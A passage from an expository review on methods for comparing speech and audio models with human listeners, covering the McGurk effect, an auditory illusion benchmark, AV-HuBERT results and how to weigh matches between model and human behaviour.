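Lepori and Firestone recruited 100 people for each experiment and excluded those who failed attention or equipment checks. Playing a clip backwards preserves its length, loudness and mix of frequencies, so listeners couldn't use those to tell speech from non-speech. In the word tasks, listeners might hear "It is no use crying over spilled" and choose between "milk" and "medicine".

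A listener could choose "milk" after recognising only "crying". The arithmetic problems required more, but someone who heard only "minus" could still improve their chances by choosing the smaller number. Lepori and Firestone therefore looked separately at the problems where this kind of guess would be wrong, and people still got 67.8 percent of them right.

These results show partial understanding. If people either knew the missing word or guessed, 67.6 percent correct means they knew it about 35 percent of the time. The word tasks also used the 20 phrases that earlier participants had most reliably identified as speech. None of the five experiments asked for a transcript, so the evidence that people can't transcribe such speech comes from the earlier study, with different listeners and phrases. The recogniser was an older kind with no neural network, so the results are weak evidence about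 wav2vec 2.0 or Whisper.

They do show that a demanding task can hide an ability that people and a machine partly share. A demanding task can also hide what a model knows. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a text model that can't answer a psychological test in the required format, but may still show the relevant knowledge in the probabilities it gives to different continuations. Transcription is similarly demanding, because wav2vec 2.0 may detect some sign of "clean" and still write "cleam".

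An easier task doesn't necessarily help people and models equally. *SonicBench* (2026) tested how well audio language models, which answer questions about recordings, judge the physical properties of sounds. Three people did consistently better when comparing two sounds than when identifying a property of one, but the models did not. The measured gap between people and models could therefore depend on the task, though three people are too few to estimate by how much.

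### Fixed choices can also change the answer

In the McGurk effect, people listen to "ba" while watching a video of someone saying "ga", and many report "da", which is called a fusion response. The effect is a useful example here because psychologists have tested the same clips while asking for different kinds of answer.

Basu Mallick, Magnotti and Beauchamp (2015), in *Variability and stability in the McGurk effect*, showed eight clips to two groups. Fusion responses made up 42 percent of answers in the group that typed whatever they heard and 69 percent in the group that chose from a list. The estimated effect of the answer format was 18 percentage points after adjusting for differences between people and clips.

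*Rethinking the McGurk effect as a perceptual illusion* (Getz and Toscano, 2021) reports an even wider range with another set of clips. The table shows how often people answered "da" to the mismatched clips.

| Setting | Typed answer | Choice of three |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, with some real "da" clips | 10.8% | 12.3% |
| Online, with some real "da" clips | 16.7% | 42.6% |
| Online, without real "da" clips | 19.3% | 60.4% |

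The online participants were older, and older people gave more fusion responses, which may explain much of the difference between the laboratory and online results. But age doesn't explain why the answer format made so much difference online. Many people who typed their answers wrote something like "tha" or "la", which the other group couldn't choose. Getz and Toscano conclude that fusion responses reflect a decision about what to answer more than what people hear.

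This seems to conflict with Lepori and Firestone's recommendation of fixed choices. But their tasks had correct answers, so people who understood nothing would have scored about 50 percent. A mismatched McGurk clip has no correct answer, so if a list of options leads people to choose "da" without hearing it, their answers look exactly like a stronger illusion. To detect this, an experimenter needs other clips for which "da" would be wrong.

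### Why a test of illusions needs control trials

*Auditory Illusion Benchmark for Large Audio Language Models* (Kim, Hong and Lee, 2026) tested whether models report the same illusions as people. It used ten illusions from music, speech and other sounds, including phonemic restoration and the missing fundamental, in which people hear a pitch whose frequency is absent from the sound. Twenty listeners and ten models answered questions with two or three options. All the listeners had absolute pitch, the ability to name a note without a reference, because some illusions required judgements about particular notes.

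The researchers define an illusion susceptibility index:

$$\text{index} = \text{HLA} - \text{RA}$$

Human-likeness accuracy (HLA) is how often the model gives the answer that most listeners gave, and reality alignment (RA) is how often it gives the physically correct answer. The index is HLA minus RA, so a model that always reports the illusion scores 1 and one that always reports the physical sound scores −1. The best model, Audio Flamingo 3, gave the most common human answer 59.5 percent of the time and the physically correct one 14.0 percent of the time, for an index of 0.455.

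A program that doesn't process the sound can do better, scoring 0.799 by always giving the most common illusion answer to each kind of question. The benchmark therefore includes 4,444 control recordings, which closely resemble its 10,385 illusion recordings but shouldn't produce illusions. For phonemic restoration, a suitable control would be a word with an obvious silent gap, which listeners should call incomplete. A program that always answers "complete" would get this wrong.

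The fixed strategy is clearest in the controls for illusions that depend on acoustics or basic hearing, such as the missing fundamental. On these illusions, the model scored 1, the maximum, on the index but got only 11 percent of the controls right. Audio Flamingo 3 got 40.4 percent of the same controls right, which is worse than guessing, so some of its apparent susceptibility probably comes from a preference for certain answers.

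The wording of the prompt also affected the results. When Kim and colleagues reworded the prompts for three models, the index of Qwen2-Audio-Instruct fell by 0.6, from −0.297 to −0.896, although the recordings and the model were the same. The indices of the other two models changed by 0.12 or less. A researcher who tests only one wording could easily mistake an effect of the prompt for a property of how the model processes speech.

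The human score is 1 by definition, because the researchers took the majority answer for each recording and kept only recordings that produced the intended illusion. An individual who reported the illusion 80 percent of the time and the physical sound 20 percent of the time would score 0.6. Comparing a model's 0.455 with 1 therefore exaggerates how far the model is from a typical person. Listeners without absolute pitch might also answer some questions differently.

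Comparing types of illusion is less sensitive to these problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −0.478 on illusions that come mainly from acoustics or basic hearing, and 0.385 on those that also depend on knowledge of speech or music. Kim and colleagues suggest that the human-like answers come from learned expectations about language and music, not from hearing sounds as people do. But the model answered only 53.5 percent of the controls for the second group correctly, so part of its positive score may be a preference for certain answers.

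### One network and many people

*Artificial Rigidities vs. Biological Noise* (Portillo López, 2026) tested the McGurk effect in AV-HuBERT, a version of HuBERT that processes video of the speaker's lips as well as sound. The model received 25 mismatched clips, and 44 Spanish speakers each saw one. The ranges in this table are 95 percent Wilson intervals, calculated as in the assimilation experiment.

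| Answer | AV-HuBERT | Plausible range | People | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ba" (the sound) | 8 of 25 (32.0%) | 17–52% | 14 of 44 (31.8%) | 20–47% |
| "da" (fusion) | 17 of 25 (68.0%) | 48–83% | 21 of 44 (47.7%) | 34–62% |
| "ga" (the lips) | 0 of 25 | 0–13% | 6 of 44 (13.6%) | 6–27% |
| "pa" | 0 of 25 | 0–13% | 3 of 44 (6.8%) | 2–18% |

Portillo López calls the agreement on "ba" a "striking quantitative isomorphism" and concludes that the model has captured how strongly people rely on sound. But if the model had answered "ba" to one more clip, its rate would have been 36 percent. The true rates could differ by about 23 percentage points in either direction.

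The 20-percentage-point difference in fusion ("da" answers) is also uncertain. If people and the model had the same true rate, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten. The data are therefore weak evidence that people and the model differ in "da" answers, and also weak evidence that they are similar in "ba" answers.

The clearest difference is in the remaining answers, "ga" and "pa", which people gave nine times and the model never gave. If those nine answers had been spread at random over the 69 trials, all nine would have come from people only about once in 80 times. However, the analysis focused on the model's probabilities for "ba", "da" and "ga", which may have made "pa" less likely to appear among its answers.

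The control test of the model is more convincing. When the sound and video both said "ba", the model output "ba" for 24 of 25 clips, so "da" wasn't its default output. The experiment had no equivalent control for people, because each person saw only a mismatched clip.

Portillo López also contrasts the model's rigid behaviour with "biological noise" in people. A single answer from each person can't show that people respond randomly, because 44 people could produce the same totals whether each always gave the same answer or answered unpredictably. Basu Mallick and colleagues showed the same clips repeatedly and found that, for a typical clip, 77 percent of people reported fusion almost always or almost never. Each person's overall rate changed very little over a year. Much of the variation therefore comes from stable differences between people.

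An average can hide differences between clips. One of Basu Mallick and colleagues' participants reported fusion 50 percent of the time overall, but rarely for six of the 12 clips and nearly always for five others. A network could have the same average but a quite different pattern across the clips.

In *The McGurk effect is similar in native Mandarin Chinese and American English*, Magnotti, Basu Mallick and colleagues (2025) tested 307 people and found that the average rate of the effect ranged from 14 to 83 percent depending on the clip. They recommend using more than 50 people per group and a variety of clips. A study with 15 people per group would have only an 18 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points.

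Because clips differ so much, it would be better to check whether the model reports fusion on the same clips as people do. Portillo López had fewer than two human answers per clip, which is too few to tell. If all 44 people had seen each of the 25 clips several times, the researcher could have compared the model with each person as well as with the average.

Some audio studies have begun to compare models with individual listeners. *VIPBench* (2026) tested how people and models judge the identity of voices. It calculated how often each of 806 listeners agreed with the majority of the others, and where each model would rank among them. The voice-recognition model Resemblyzer agreed with the majority more often than 72 percent of the listeners, and Whisper more often than 19 percent. Unlike a human average, a ranking like this shows whether a model falls within the normal human range.

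How researchers combine people's answers can also change the conclusion. In *Probing Large Audio-Language Models for Compositional Understanding of Sounding Actions* (2026), four people did the same four-option task as the models. On the easier recordings, they were right 86.4 percent of the time on average, but their majority vote was right 96.5 percent of the time. The best model scored 78.0 percent, which is 8.4 percentage points below the individual average and 18.5 below the majority vote. The individual average is the appropriate comparison for judging whether the model does as well as one listener.

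### Making the tasks more alike

Researchers can change the model's task, the people's task or both. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) calls a comparison "species-fair" if it puts similar constraints on the person and the machine.

The word-detection probe that Pouw and colleagues propose could closely match the listeners' task in the assimilation experiment. It would take the embeddings of "clean" on its own and of the whole sentence, and output "yes" or "no". A researcher could train the probe and set its threshold on ordinary recordings, whereas Jiang and colleagues set their threshold on the unviable ones. As with any probe, the result wouldn't show whether the model uses the information when it transcribes.

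Asking people to transcribe the recordings given to the model may be simpler. If they wrote "clean spoon" as often as wav2vec 2.0 did, the model's 40 percent compensation rate in unviable contexts would no longer look unusual. The researcher could then repeat the test with a choice between "clean" and "cleam", because people may correct a strange word without noticing it.

In the speech-timing study by Tuttösí and colleagues, a researcher could give Whisper the same four options as the French speakers. The researcher would put each word into the sentence, calculate its probability with Whisper's decoder and count the most probable word as the answer.

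The model and the listeners should also get instructions and practice that are as similar as possible. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that people often get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while models answer without any examples. Portillo López's participants, for instance, had a short practice session, but AV-HuBERT had no training on the task. If a model accepts written instructions, a researcher can include the same practice items in the prompt and test several wordings.

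Another solution is to choose a task that suits both people and models. Millet and Dunbar chose to test whether each could tell speech sounds apart because ordinary recognisers can in principle do this. They also took their sounds from continuous speech, rather than using the carefully pronounced syllables or single words that psychologists often use. Those recordings are clear to people but unlike most of a recogniser's training data, so a model could fail on them because of the speaking style, even if it uses the relevant cue in ordinary speech.

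### Does a match show how people listen?

In their 2025 commentary, de Heer Kloots and colleagues argue that speech models can help to explain human language when the model and the listeners do the same task and their answers closely match. A model can then be a proof of concept that a certain kind of learning is enough to produce a certain behaviour. They use this kind of argument to claim that learners don't need built-in phonemes.

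This argument requires only that the network really shows the behaviour and that the researcher knows what went into its training. The network doesn't have to work like a brain. The commentary also cites an experiment on detecting rule-like patterns in sequences of tones or syllables, in which networks trained on music or environmental sounds resembled people more than networks trained only on speech did. This suggests that some abilities useful for language could develop from hearing in general, though experiments on people are needed to test whether they do so in humans.

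The claim that a model and people use the same mechanism is much stronger than the claim that they behave alike, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Like people, wav2vec 2.0 compensates for assimilation more often in viable contexts. So do the best of Jiang and colleagues' recognisers, which have no neural network. At least two quite different mechanisms can therefore produce this result, so matching it doesn't show which of them, if either, people use.

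How much a match counts for depends on how likely it would be if the mechanisms were different:

$$\frac{P(\text{same}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{different}\mid\text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{same})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{different})} \times \frac{P(\text{same})}{P(\text{different})}$$

Suppose that a model with the human mechanism would match people 90 percent of the time, and a model with another mechanism would match them 80 percent of the time. A match then multiplies the odds that the model has the human mechanism by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If models with other mechanisms matched people only 10 percent of the time, a match would multiply those odds by 9.

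The formula also shows why different tasks are a problem. In the example, the chance of a match is 90 percent if the mechanisms are the same and 80 percent if they differ. A mismatch is therefore twice as likely if they differ, so it halves the odds that they are the same. But if the difference in tasks lowers the chance of a match to 80 percent even when the mechanisms are the same, neither a match nor a mismatch is evidence about the mechanism.

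The most useful tests are those that a model is unlikely to pass just by recognising speech well. A preference for /r/ after /t/ isn't very informative, because any system that has learned which English sounds go together should show it. It would be more surprising if a model understood compressed speech better when silence was added, as people do. A match on several such effects would be stronger evidence than a match on one, especially if the model also made the same mistakes as people.

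A model can also suggest a new experiment on people, such as the one Pouw and colleagues propose to test how much of the next word listeners need. If one consonant were enough for people, as it seems to be for wav2vec 2.0, the match would be stronger evidence than agreement with an already known effect, because the prediction could easily have been wrong. The match would still not show that people use anything like an attention head to carry the information.

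*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) recommends stating in advance which aspect of human behaviour a model should capture. This matters for speech models because even their advocates don't expect them to resemble people in every way. De Heer Kloots and colleagues point out that in many networks built to model cognition, the same connections work in both directions, but current speech models lack this property. In a model of language, it would mean that speaking and understanding draw on the same knowledge. Wav2vec 2.0 could therefore be a good model of how experience with sound shapes the recognition of consonants but a poor model of how people connect listening with speaking.
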